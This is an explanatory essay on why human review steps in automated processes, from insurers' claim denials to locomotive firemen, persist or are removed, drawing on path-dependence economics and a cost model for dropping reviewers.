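# Why Some Human Checkpoints Survive Automation and Others Are Removed

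## What is a human checkpoint, and when does it count as a legacy role?

A human checkpoint is a step in an automated process where a person must watch, approve, or be able to stop what the machine does. Train crews, airline pilots, radiologists, benefits officers and programmers who review machine-written code work at such checkpoints. Statutes, union contracts, company policies or habit protect them. Some checkpoints last for decades after the technology becomes able to run without them, while employers remove others that still prevent harm. Sometimes the post remains on paper after the checking has stopped.

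When an American health insurer receives a bill for a blood test, for example, it must decide whether the test was medically necessary. Ordinarily, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Many states require that review before an insurer may refuse payment on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a shorter process. Cigna had drawn up a list, known as PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

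Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a proposed class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. Courthouse News reported that the judge had let part of the suit proceed because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care. As of the *Joint Stipulation* (August 2026), the two sides were still taking depositions, and trial was set for 30 November 2027.

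### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the process cannot act without their approval. A person on the loop monitors, and can intervene in, a process that acts by itself. A person out of the loop takes no part while the process runs. The widely used version of this scheme comes from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input.

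Cigna's medical directors were in the loop for denials, since no denial went out without a signature. If the software had issued the denials itself while a doctor watched the totals and could halt the run, the doctor would have been on the loop. Nobody was in either position for payments, because by Cigna's own description the system approves correctly coded claims automatically. A single process can therefore have a person in the loop for one kind of decision but not for another. This split is reasonable because a wrongful denial harms a patient, who may not know how to contest it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same division, with AI handling straightforward approvals and a medical professional assessing the harder requests.

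The labels describe a person's position in a process but don't specify what the person can do there. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes the European Union's expert group on AI, which defined in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A doctor who could open each file but never does would satisfy that definition. Having time to intervene matters as much as having the formal power to do so. Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter W. Singer on a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, whose operator has half a second to veto the machine. The organisation therefore classes a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is too limited to count, even if a person is on the loop.

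### Overseeing the work and doing the work

Oversight means watching, approving or stopping work, while production means doing it. A simple test is to imagine the person absent for a day. If the output would stop, the role is production, and if it would continue unchecked, the role is oversight. A nurse who reads a file and works out whether a test was justified is producing a decision, while a doctor who signs off the software's verdict is overseeing one. Many jobs, such as an airline pilot's, mix the two.

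*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that where firms deploy generative AI, professional and technical workers increasingly supervise processes they used to carry out by hand. Some of the resulting jobs consist of tedious review of machine-written text, while others involve interpretation and troubleshooting that take more skill than before.

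History has more clear examples of automation replacing production roles than oversight roles. Telephone operators connected calls and elevator operators drove the cars. When machines took over, anyone could see that the call went through or that the car reached the right floor, and historians can date the change and count the jobs. An overseer mostly prevents accidents, and a prevented accident leaves no record. Oversight roles also tend to grow out of production roles, so by the time people argue about removing the overseer, nobody agrees on what that person is there to do.

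We can therefore learn little from the older cases about what happens to safety once a checker leaves, because a correctly connected call didn't need a second person to check it. They are good evidence, though, of how long wages, contracts, equipment costs and customers' habits can keep a person in a job that a machine could do.

### Four outcomes, two tests

Once a machine can do the underlying task, a human checkpoint can end up in one of four conditions. It may stay and still work. It may become a legacy role, which survives because removing it is costly or forbidden, even though its checking is no longer worth its cost to society. It may become nominal, existing on paper without changing outcomes. Or the organisation may remove it. The two tests for distinguishing these conditions are whether the person changes outcomes and whether that change is worth its cost.

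| Outcome | Does the person change outcomes? | Is the change worth its cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and works | Yes | Yes | An outside doctor reads a patient's file and reverses an insurer's wrongful refusal |
| Stays as a legacy role | Somewhat | No | A fireman rides a diesel locomotive, which has no fire to tend, and his lookout duty prevents too little harm to justify the post |
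| Stays but is nominal | No | There is no change to value | A doctor signs fifty denials in ten seconds |
| Removed | Not any longer | Depends on what the person used to catch | A programmer switches off the prompt that asks for approval before an AI tool runs a command |

The fireman's place in the table is conditional because railroads and unions fought for decades over how much the lookout was worth. The example of the outside doctor comes from ProPublica's reporting. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood draw, an independent reviewer who had read the file found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it.

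The first test is harder to apply than it looks. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The word "positive" matters because a reviewer who overrules correct outputs as often as wrong ones changes many outcomes without improving them overall. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives organisations ways to measure effectiveness, including how often reviewers override the system, what share of errors they detect, and how they decide when the system's advice is withheld.

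Override frequency alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Someone who overrules one decision in a thousand may be supervising excellent software or may have stopped reading. The checklist's remedy is to plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. Suppose an insurer slips 50 unjustified denials into a pile of 1,000. A doctor who catches 40 of them is reading the files, while one who catches none is signing without reading. This test still misses part of a checkpoint's effect, because people upstream may take more care when they know someone will review their work.

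An outsider can get a rougher measure from appeals. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people, in which appeals overturned nearly 82% of contested refusals of prior authorization. That figure is troubling for whatever review came before, but it does not mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because patients appeal only a small fraction and presumably pick the stronger cases.

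The result of the second test depends on whose costs are counted, because a firm can save money by dropping a reviewer whom society should want to keep. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial on the ordinary route can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would produce about 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews would have used up the whole saving, so the denials would save money only if almost nobody examined them. Careful review therefore failed the test for Cigna. Society must also count the bills that moved to patients and any justified care they later went without, so review might pass the test for society. The outside doctor's reversal recovered only $350. If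 external review is worth its cost, that is because of larger claims and its effect on how insurers behave.

Confusing a nominal checkpoint with a legacy role leads to the wrong remedy. The person in a legacy role does check, and the checking is not worth the money, whereas the checking at a nominal checkpoint has never been tested. Doctors who caught nothing in 1.2 seconds might catch something in ten minutes, and the software may be making exactly the errors that the law put a doctor there to find.

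### Why survival settles neither question

A checkpoint's survival shows only that something keeps it in place. A medical director signed Van Terheyden's first refusal, so a regulator checking only for signatures would have found nothing missing. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had reviewed and approved the idea. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law forum, asks whether "mere presence" in human intervention generally implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EDPS says that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful results.

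A checkpoint can also become nominal unintentionally, when the reviewer's job description stays the same but the review has less effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills needed to oversee them. This is a position paper based on earlier work on automation, so it gives a reason to look for such a decline but does not measure it. Mello and colleagues describe another cause, in which a medical reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer because an AI tool has assembled the evidence and written the summary.

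The removal of a checkpoint doesn't show that it was useless, either. An employer may drop a reviewer because the checks had become worthless, or because the harm they prevented would have fallen on someone other than the employer.

### Two rival expectations

One view is that competition removes any reviewer who slows the process. A machine that waits for a person loses time on every item, and the wait makes up more of the total time as the machine gets faster. A firm can undercut competitors that keep the wait by removing it, and an army that keeps it may lose a firefight. The US Air Force, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, predicted that by 2030 humans would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". The executive who built PxDx reasoned similarly that manually reviewing every refusal would mean hiring many more medical directors, which was "not efficient".

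The opposite view is that institutions keep people in roles long after they are needed. Laws, licences, labour contracts and liability rules outlive the conditions that produced them, and the people who would bear the burden of changing them often would not benefit. Economists and political scientists study this as path dependence and lock-in. Supporters can point out that technical feasibility has seldom determined when a job disappeared.

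Both pressures can act on the same role, and Cigna's case, as ProPublica reports it, looks like an example. State law kept the doctor's signature in place, but because of the cost of review, the signature no longer reflected a real check. If that pattern is general, nominal checkpoints should be most common where a rule protects the role but nobody measures the checking.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). The practitioners build software with generative AI or put it into products, in fields from telecoms and defence to banking and insurance. Nearly all described a person in the loop as today's default. Many anticipated a move to on-the-loop supervision, which is still exceptional, but none reported taking the further step of having people only set goals and limits while the AI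 works largely unsupervised. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted to start with humans in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. He also recalled engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and tripped its kill switch.

The sample is small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and a forecast is weaker evidence than an actual removal. The same Air Force planners also made a similar forecast before 2012, when they wrote that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it.

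Two of the interviews bear on the rival expectations. A retail bank requires a person in the loop for every AI system, even though its AI only assists. The engineering lead conceded that this slowed work down but defended it as a deliberate trade for lower risk. The reviewers may therefore hold a legacy role, but confirming that would require counting what they catch. At a defence surveillance firm, the architect said that on-the-loop operation was technically possible but ruled out by national law, which assigns responsibility for lethal decisions to humans. He expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

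## What does lock-in theory explain, and is the evidence for it sound?

Economists developed lock-in theory mainly by studying machines and technical standards, and their best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) used the keyboard's history to illustrate path dependence, in which earlier choices or events shape later outcomes. He argued that remote and partly accidental events could settle an outcome that economists would normally explain by its merits. If jobs persist in the same way, a human checkpoint could remain after it stops being useful, without anyone having decided to keep it.

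### Three conditions and a keyboard

In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine whose typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result. When a bar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter. By David's account, Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce these clashes. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout now called QWERTY after its first six letters. Researchers cited by Smithsonian Magazine instead credit the layout to the needs of telegraph operators.

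QWERTY's early lead was small, with probably about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon built typewriters without typebars, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David attributes this change to three conditions that came with touch typing in the late 1880s.

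**Technical interrelatedness** means that the parts of a system must fit together. A typewriter was little use to an office without a typist who had memorised its layout, and touch typing had developed on Remington's keyboard. An office choosing a machine therefore had to consider which typists it could hire.

**Economies of scale** here mean that the system became cheaper for each user as more people adopted it. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it made the machine more useful to other offices. David compares this to drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another ball of the same colour. A few early draws can shift the odds of all later ones, and if the feedback is strong enough, almost all the balls will eventually be one colour.

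**Quasi-irreversible investment** is spending that people can't easily recover or redirect. Typists who knew one layout could learn another only at some cost, while manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

The conditions work together to produce lock-in. If typists could have learned a new layout in an afternoon, no office would have worried about the supply of trained staff. If each office had trained its own typists and kept them for life, it could have chosen a keyboard regardless of what other offices used.

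### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled lock-in mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the assumptions. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopter's old equipment has just worn out, so they must choose immediately, and they keep what they choose. Half the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both types also gain from choosing a technology that others have already adopted.

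Suppose that *n*<sub>A</sub> people have already adopted A and *n*<sub>B</sub> have adopted B. An S adopter has a basic payoff of *a* from A and a higher one, *b*, from B, and gains *s* for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. They will choose A when

*a* + *s n*<sub>A</sub> > *b* + *s n*<sub>B</sub>.

Moving the basic payoffs to one side gives *s*(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) > *b* − *a*, and dividing by *s* gives

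*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

The left side is A's lead. The right side is the strength of the S adopter's own preference divided by the influence of each earlier adopter. If *a* = 8, *b* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, the threshold is 2/0.5 = 4. The table shows what an S adopter would do if ten people had already chosen B.

| Earlier adopters of A | A's lead | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | S adopter's choice |
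|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 15 | B |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 14 | 4 | 15 | 15 | Indifferent |
| 15 | 5 | 15.5 | 15 | A |

R adopters preferred A from the start, so once A leads by more than 4, everyone chooses it and the lead can only grow. Likewise, everyone chooses B once its lead is large enough. Between the two thresholds, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. Arthur showed that this random walk eventually crosses one of the thresholds. When the two types' payoffs mirror each other, A and B have equal chances of winning, and knowing everyone's preferences doesn't help an observer predict the winner.

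Lock-in happens sooner when the crowd's pull (*s*) is stronger. If indifferent adopters follow their own taste, lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average with *s* = 0.5. With *s* = 0.1, the threshold rises to 20 and the average wait to 441 adoptions. If *s* is zero, lock-in never happens.

Arthur also concluded that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to make the next S adopter choose B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 48.

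This version of the model demonstrates lock-in but not waste, because R adopters are better off with A and S adopters would have been better off with B. To show waste, Arthur used a second example in which all adopters are alike. The first person to adopt A receives 10, while the first to adopt B would receive only 4. Each option's payoff rises with every ten people who adopt it, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. Everyone chooses A, because B's payoff stays at 4 as long as no one adopts it. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen B from the start. Summed over a hundred adopters, with ten at each step, A yields 1,450 and B would have yielded 1,750.

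### Three degrees of path dependence

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the theory's most persistent critics, think economists have treated several different claims as one. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguished three degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. For example, a factory owner may be committed to a power system for decades, but may have accounted for that when choosing it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time, and switching now would cost more than it would gain. People may regret such a choice, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to take a better alternative that was known and feasible.

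Only the third degree involves a remediable inefficiency, a bad outcome that a known and feasible change would have improved even after counting the cost of the change. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) links this to a standard proposed by the economist Oliver Williamson. Under that standard, a critic who wants to show that a market has failed must name a specific remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including administration.

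Liebowitz and Margolis then applied the distinction to Arthur's second example. If adopters know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can see that B will be better and choose it together. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is a reasonable mistake, which makes the outcome second-degree. A third-degree failure requires someone who knows B is better but does nothing about it. That person could make money by acquiring B, paying the early adopters to join and charging the later ones. The two also asked why anyone would adopt early if those who wait get a higher payoff.

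Arthur assumes that adopters can't wait and that nobody owns either technology, which rules out both escapes. The disagreement is therefore more about how often real choices resemble his model than about the mathematics.

### The typing trials

The keyboard was supposed to show that third-degree cases exist. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, designed an alternative layout that he said was faster and easier to learn. David wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining typists within their first ten days back at full-time work. If so, nearly every employer of typists was passing up an enormous return.

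Liebowitz and Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They later retold their investigation for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They found a copy of the Navy report at Dvorak International after several major libraries failed to locate one.

The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A second group of 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from a starting speed of 29 words a minute. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. It also compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four, which hides some of the QWERTY group's improvement. Liebowitz and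 Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut that group's measured gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the gain would be above 50%, still less than Dvorak's 75% but much closer to it.

Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 experiment. Dvorak also held the patent on the keyboard and had received at least $130,000 in research grants from a Carnegie education body. The figures came from someone with a stake in the result, though that doesn't prove they were wrong.

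Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, which manages property and supplies for the US government. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speeds on Dvorak machines. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Two smaller studies in the 1970s also found slow progress. After 104 hours on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before. Typists in an Oregon State University study reached 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

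Strong's trial was small too, and Liebowitz and Margolis did not consider it faultless, according to Lewin's *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001), a review sympathetic to the critics. The trial is good evidence on whether an employer should retrain experienced typists. It is weaker evidence on which layout would suit people who had never typed, as most of the workforce had not when QWERTY took over.

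Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the history. Popular accounts emphasized an 1888 contest in Cincinnati that Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, won on a QWERTY Remington. But newspapers of the time reported many such contests, and QWERTY didn't always win. In early 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

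The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who defends a moderate version of path dependence, replies that this does not address David's main explanation, that QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals taught touch typing on it first. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they did not show that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than either side and argues that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient adaptations to their users' needs, which would mean that accident played little part in their success.

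### What David and Arthur can answer

David avoided debating the keyboard for years. When he responded, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he argued that his critics had mistaken an illustration for the theory. A process can be path dependent even if every possible result is equally efficient. To establish path dependence, a historian has to show that several stable paths were open and that people took one of them for reasons unrelated to the consequences that interest us now.

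David also objected to how his critics assigned the burden of proof. Under standard welfare economics, a competitive market isn't guaranteed to find the best option when each user's choice affects what the others gain. David argued that in such cases, those who believe the market chose well should have to show it. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists didn't adopt a better keyboard if one existed. David called this reasoning circular because it assumes that someone would already have corrected any market failure.

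David also argued that economists can undercount the cost of a poor arrangement. People patch it over the years, and each patch costs money. An economist who looks only at the present may find that one more patch is cheaper than starting again, and miss what the earlier patches cost. His example was the "millennium bug", the two-digit dates in old software, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix.

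These are good arguments about what path dependence means, but they do not make the original evidence sounder. In 1985 David wrote that the industry settled on "the wrong system", and he repeated the ten-day claim as fact. He does not defend the Navy figures in his 1999 reply.

The best defence of Arthur's model is that people often cannot foresee how a technology will develop. Puffert points out that the Nobel-winning economist Kenneth Arrow took this view in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers. Adopters may choose A because they wrongly expect it to stay ahead, and by the time they learn otherwise, switching is too expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis would class that as second-degree path dependence. The two sides could then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the case matters. Arthur's supporters can also point to technology companies, which began to plan around increasing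 returns in the 1990s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

Some of the keyboard dispute is now settled. The Navy study is weaker evidence than David took it to be, and retraining experienced typists probably doesn't pay. It remains unclear whether accident or merit gave QWERTY its lead. Estimates of Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY also differ. The ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put it at 2% to 6%, while Donald Norman, a specialist in the design of everyday objects, told Puffert it was about 10%.

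### A stronger case than the keyboard

Britain's coal wagons are better evidence that an inefficient arrangement can last. Railways there carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert relies on research by Peter Scott, who estimated that larger modern wagons would have cut the relevant operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, which another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in defense of the small wagons.

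Many wagons belonged to collieries and other private owners, not to the railways. This suited both sides in the nineteenth century, when regulators made rules to protect the owners from exploitation by the railways. By the twentieth century, those rules obliged railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Replacing them was therefore worthwhile for the country but unprofitable for the railways, and it happened only after the government nationalised coal and the railways following the Second World War.

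Puffert hesitates to call this a third-degree case, because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the owners' rights sooner. It still resembles the problem of a surviving job more closely than the keyboard does, because a rule that had once protected people from a real risk stayed in force after conditions changed and gave those people a claim on anyone who wanted to modernise.

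### What holds a job in place?

A job has no network of users, so a doctor who reviews claims for one insurer does not become more useful when other insurers employ doctors too. A firm that eliminates a post also keeps most of the savings, which gives it the profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis expect to break a bad lock-in. Arthur's model is therefore a poor default explanation for a surviving checkpoint. If a job is locked in, the cause must be something other than a network of users.

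David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended his theory from technologies to organisations. People need time to learn roles such as judge and advocate or doctor and patient, and the effort is a sunk cost. Unlike a machine, a role improves with use. Organisations also build their procedures around one another, so changing one disturbs the rest. They fit new rules to old precedents because consistency makes the rules easier to teach and predict. David warned against taking the comparison with technologies too far, since organisations consist of people with wills of their own. That difference matters here because people can strike or lobby a legislature.

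The interrelatedness comes from connected tasks, because the person at a checkpoint usually has other tasks too, and other people's work depends on them. AT&T, for example, had built much of its telephone service around its switchboard operators. An insurer that wants to drop the doctor's signature has to change its denial letters and appeals procedure too, and some states would have to change their laws.

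Training is the investment that people can't easily reverse. Workers who have spent years qualifying for a post lose part of that investment if the post disappears, so they have a strong reason to defend it. Employers also lose something if future supervisors learn the work in that post. Labour contracts can then make the workers' potential loss a problem for the employer, through severance pay or a right to refuse the change.

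A firm may not drop a reviewer whom the law requires, even if its workers and customers agree, whereas a typist in 1940 was free to buy a Dvorak machine. The firm must first persuade a legislature or regulator to remove the requirement. If it succeeds, its competitors usually get the same freedom without having paid for the campaign, so each firm may leave the effort to others.

Liability rules come closest to Arthur's crowd effect. Courts deciding whether a firm was negligent often consider what similar firms do. While most of an industry keeps a human reviewer, the first firm to drop one has a harder time defending itself after an accident. This legal risk falls for every firm as more of them drop the reviewer, so an industry could keep a checkpoint for decades and then abandon it quickly.

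### Organisations and politics

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed an explanation that does not depend on networks. They called it structural inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep their basic structure even when their surroundings change. Customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires repeatable routines, which make an organisation hard to change. An organisation that tries to rebuild its core is also more likely to fail for a time, because its people have to learn new routines.

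Human checkpoints fit this account well, since organisations often create them to make their work reliable and accountable. The theory also suggests that the earliest removals will be in new firms, which should be more willing than established ones to operate without the reviewer because they have no old routine to dismantle. If old and new firms keep the reviewer equally often, inertia is probably not the reason, and a law or the reviewer's usefulness is a more likely explanation.

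The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that self-reinforcing processes are especially strong in politics. People can't individually opt out of a law as they can stop buying a product. Those who hold power can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Voters and officials often can't tell which policy caused a bad result, and no rival government competes for the same citizens as shops compete for customers. Politicians also tend to plan only as far as the next election, while the gains from reform may take longer to arrive. Lawmakers often make rules hard to repeal so that their opponents can't undo them. We therefore expect checkpoints protected by statute to outlast those protected by contract, and both to outlast those that rest on habit.

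The effect of a rule or role can change even if it stays in place, and institutional theory describes two ways this can happen. One is drift, in which the rule or role stays the same while circumstances change around it. For example, a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year as prices rise. The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the idea of drift to explain how American social protection weakened without large formal cuts. The review by Cigna's medical directors may be another example of drift.

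In conversion, an existing role gets a new purpose after its first one has gone. Kathleen Thelen, another political scientist, traced how German conservatives supported craft apprenticeships in the 1890s partly to counter the labour movement, and how unions later became some of the system's main defenders. The locomotive fireman's job went through a similar change when diesel engines arrived and unions emphasised the firemen's work as lookouts.

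Drift and conversion require different evidence. If a role has drifted, an investigator needs to check whether the person still changes outcomes, since the rulebook will look the same. If a role has been converted, the investigator has to measure what the new duty prevents, since the original purpose no longer matters. People whose jobs are at risk have good reason to find a new purpose for those jobs, but that purpose may still be real.

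### The test for the later cases

For each surviving checkpoint, we should ask whether people at the time knew of a feasible arrangement that would have been better even after counting the cost of change. The best evidence that they knew of one is a comparable operation that was already running safely without the human check. An arrangement was feasible if the equipment worked and the parties had some way of reaching an agreement.

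Suppose a post costs society $10 million a year and prevents $4 million of harm a year. Removing it would permanently save $6 million a year, which is worth $120 million today at a 5% discount rate. If removal costs $50 million, keeping the post is a remediable inefficiency. If removal costs $200 million, the post is still a legacy role, but society would lose by removing it now. If the post prevents $12 million of harm a year, it isn't a legacy role.

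David's complaint about circular reasoning applies here too. If we count every obstacle as a cost, whatever survives will look efficient. New equipment, retraining and months of disrupted service use real resources, so they should be counted. Severance pay is a cost to the employer, but to society it is mostly a transfer, like the compensation owed to Britain's wagon owners. A union's or legislature's power to refuse may explain why a post survived, but it does not show that keeping the post was worthwhile.

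The same calculation applies to removals. If a reviewer prevented more harm than the post cost, including losses from delay, keeping the reviewer was the better arrangement.

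## When does it pay a firm to drop a human checkpoint?

A firm doesn't count the harm that falls on other people, so it may want to drop a reviewer who is worth keeping once that harm is included. It must also pay a one-off cost to remove the post, so it may keep a checkpoint that is useless.

### A condition for removal

The condition below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. A firm gains by removing a checkpoint if

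*N*(*c* + *d* − *p k s L*)/*r* > *R*.

Here *N* is the number of items the process handles each year, *c* is the cost of reviewing one item, and *d* is the delay cost, the loss on each item from waiting for a person. The machine gets a share *p* of the items wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *k* of those errors. Each error that gets through does damage *L*, of which the firm bears a share *s*. Multiplying *p*, *k*, *L* and *s* gives the amount the check saves the firm on an average item. If that is less than *c* + *d*, the firm would save money every year without the reviewer. Dividing the yearly saving by the discount rate *r* gives its value today, which the firm can compare with the removal cost *R*, including redesign, severance pay, strikes, lawsuits, changes to the law and lost trust. For society *s* is 1, because society bears the whole loss.

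Suppose a firm handles 1 million items a year, and each review costs $2 plus $0.50 for the delay. The reviewer catches 60% of errors, an error does $1,000 of damage, the firm bears 30% of that damage, and the discount rate is 10%. Whether dropping the review pays then depends on how often the machine is wrong.

| Machine error rate | Value of the check to the firm, per item | Value to society, per item | Cost of the check, per item | What happens |
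|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.00 | $30.00 | $2.50 | The check stays |
| 1% | $1.80 | $6.00 | $2.50 | The check goes if *R* is below $7 million, though it still does good |
| 0.2% | $0.36 | $1.20 | $2.50 | The check survives only as a legacy role, if *R* is above $21.4 million |

At a 1% error rate, removing the reviewer saves the firm $0.70 an item, or $700,000 a year, which is worth $7 million today, but it costs society $3.50 an item. At 0.2%, removing the reviewer would save money for both the firm and society, so the firm would keep the reviewer only if the cost of removal were high.

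If removal were free, the firm would drop the reviewer once the error rate fell below about 1.4%, but society would want it to wait until the rate fell below about 0.42%. A removal cost narrows this gap, and with *R* at $17.5 million the firm would also wait until 0.42%. A strong union or an old computer system that is hard to change can raise the removal cost, and so unintentionally protect the public from a firm that doesn't pay for most of its errors. If the cost is higher still, the firm will keep the reviewer even after the public has stopped benefiting.

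The condition assumes that the firm knows the error rate and that the reviewer's performance stays the same. But a firm that isn't allowed to remove a reviewer can rush them instead, which lowers both *c* and *k*. Cigna's doctors reportedly worked this way, signing denials in batches.

Firms can also overlook some of their own costs. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the bank Santander, argues that the usual savings calculation leaves out lost know-how, weaker fallbacks when several systems fail together, damaged trust, and the expense of bringing people back if a regulator later requires them. Its protocol scores a role from 0 to 1 on each of these risks and rules out full automation if any score reaches 0.70. A British loan-approval role scores about 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so the protocol has AI do the work under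 a person's supervision. The lab's staff chose the weights by consensus and tried them on stylised roles, so the scores reflect their judgement of the risks rather than losses that banks have suffered.

Lowering the machine's error rate also costs money. Peter Krass summarises research from *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Beyond a certain level, further automation can cost more than it is worth, so it pays to leave the remaining work to people even when a machine could do it. The researchers estimated that automating with computer vision would be financially attractive for work that accounts for less than 4% of US labour compensation.

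### What competition adds

At a 1% error rate, a rival without a reviewer can charge $0.70 less per item and earn the same profit. A firm that keeps its reviewer must then match the price or lose customers. If it was making only $0.50 an item, it would lose $0.20 on every sale at the lower price.

Delay cost also tends to rise as the rest of the process speeds up. A five-minute review takes up 8% of the total time when the machine spends an hour on each item, but 83% when the machine spends one minute. The delay costs more than before only if a customer or the next machine in line could use the item sooner. Once a rival delivers in one minute, customers in a hurry will leave. If that raises *d* from $0.50 to $7.50, the firm gains by dropping the reviewer even at a 5% error rate, provided removal costs less than $5 million. The check would still be worth $30 an item to society. Some of the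 firm's delay cost isn't a social cost, because a customer who moves to a rival still gets served.

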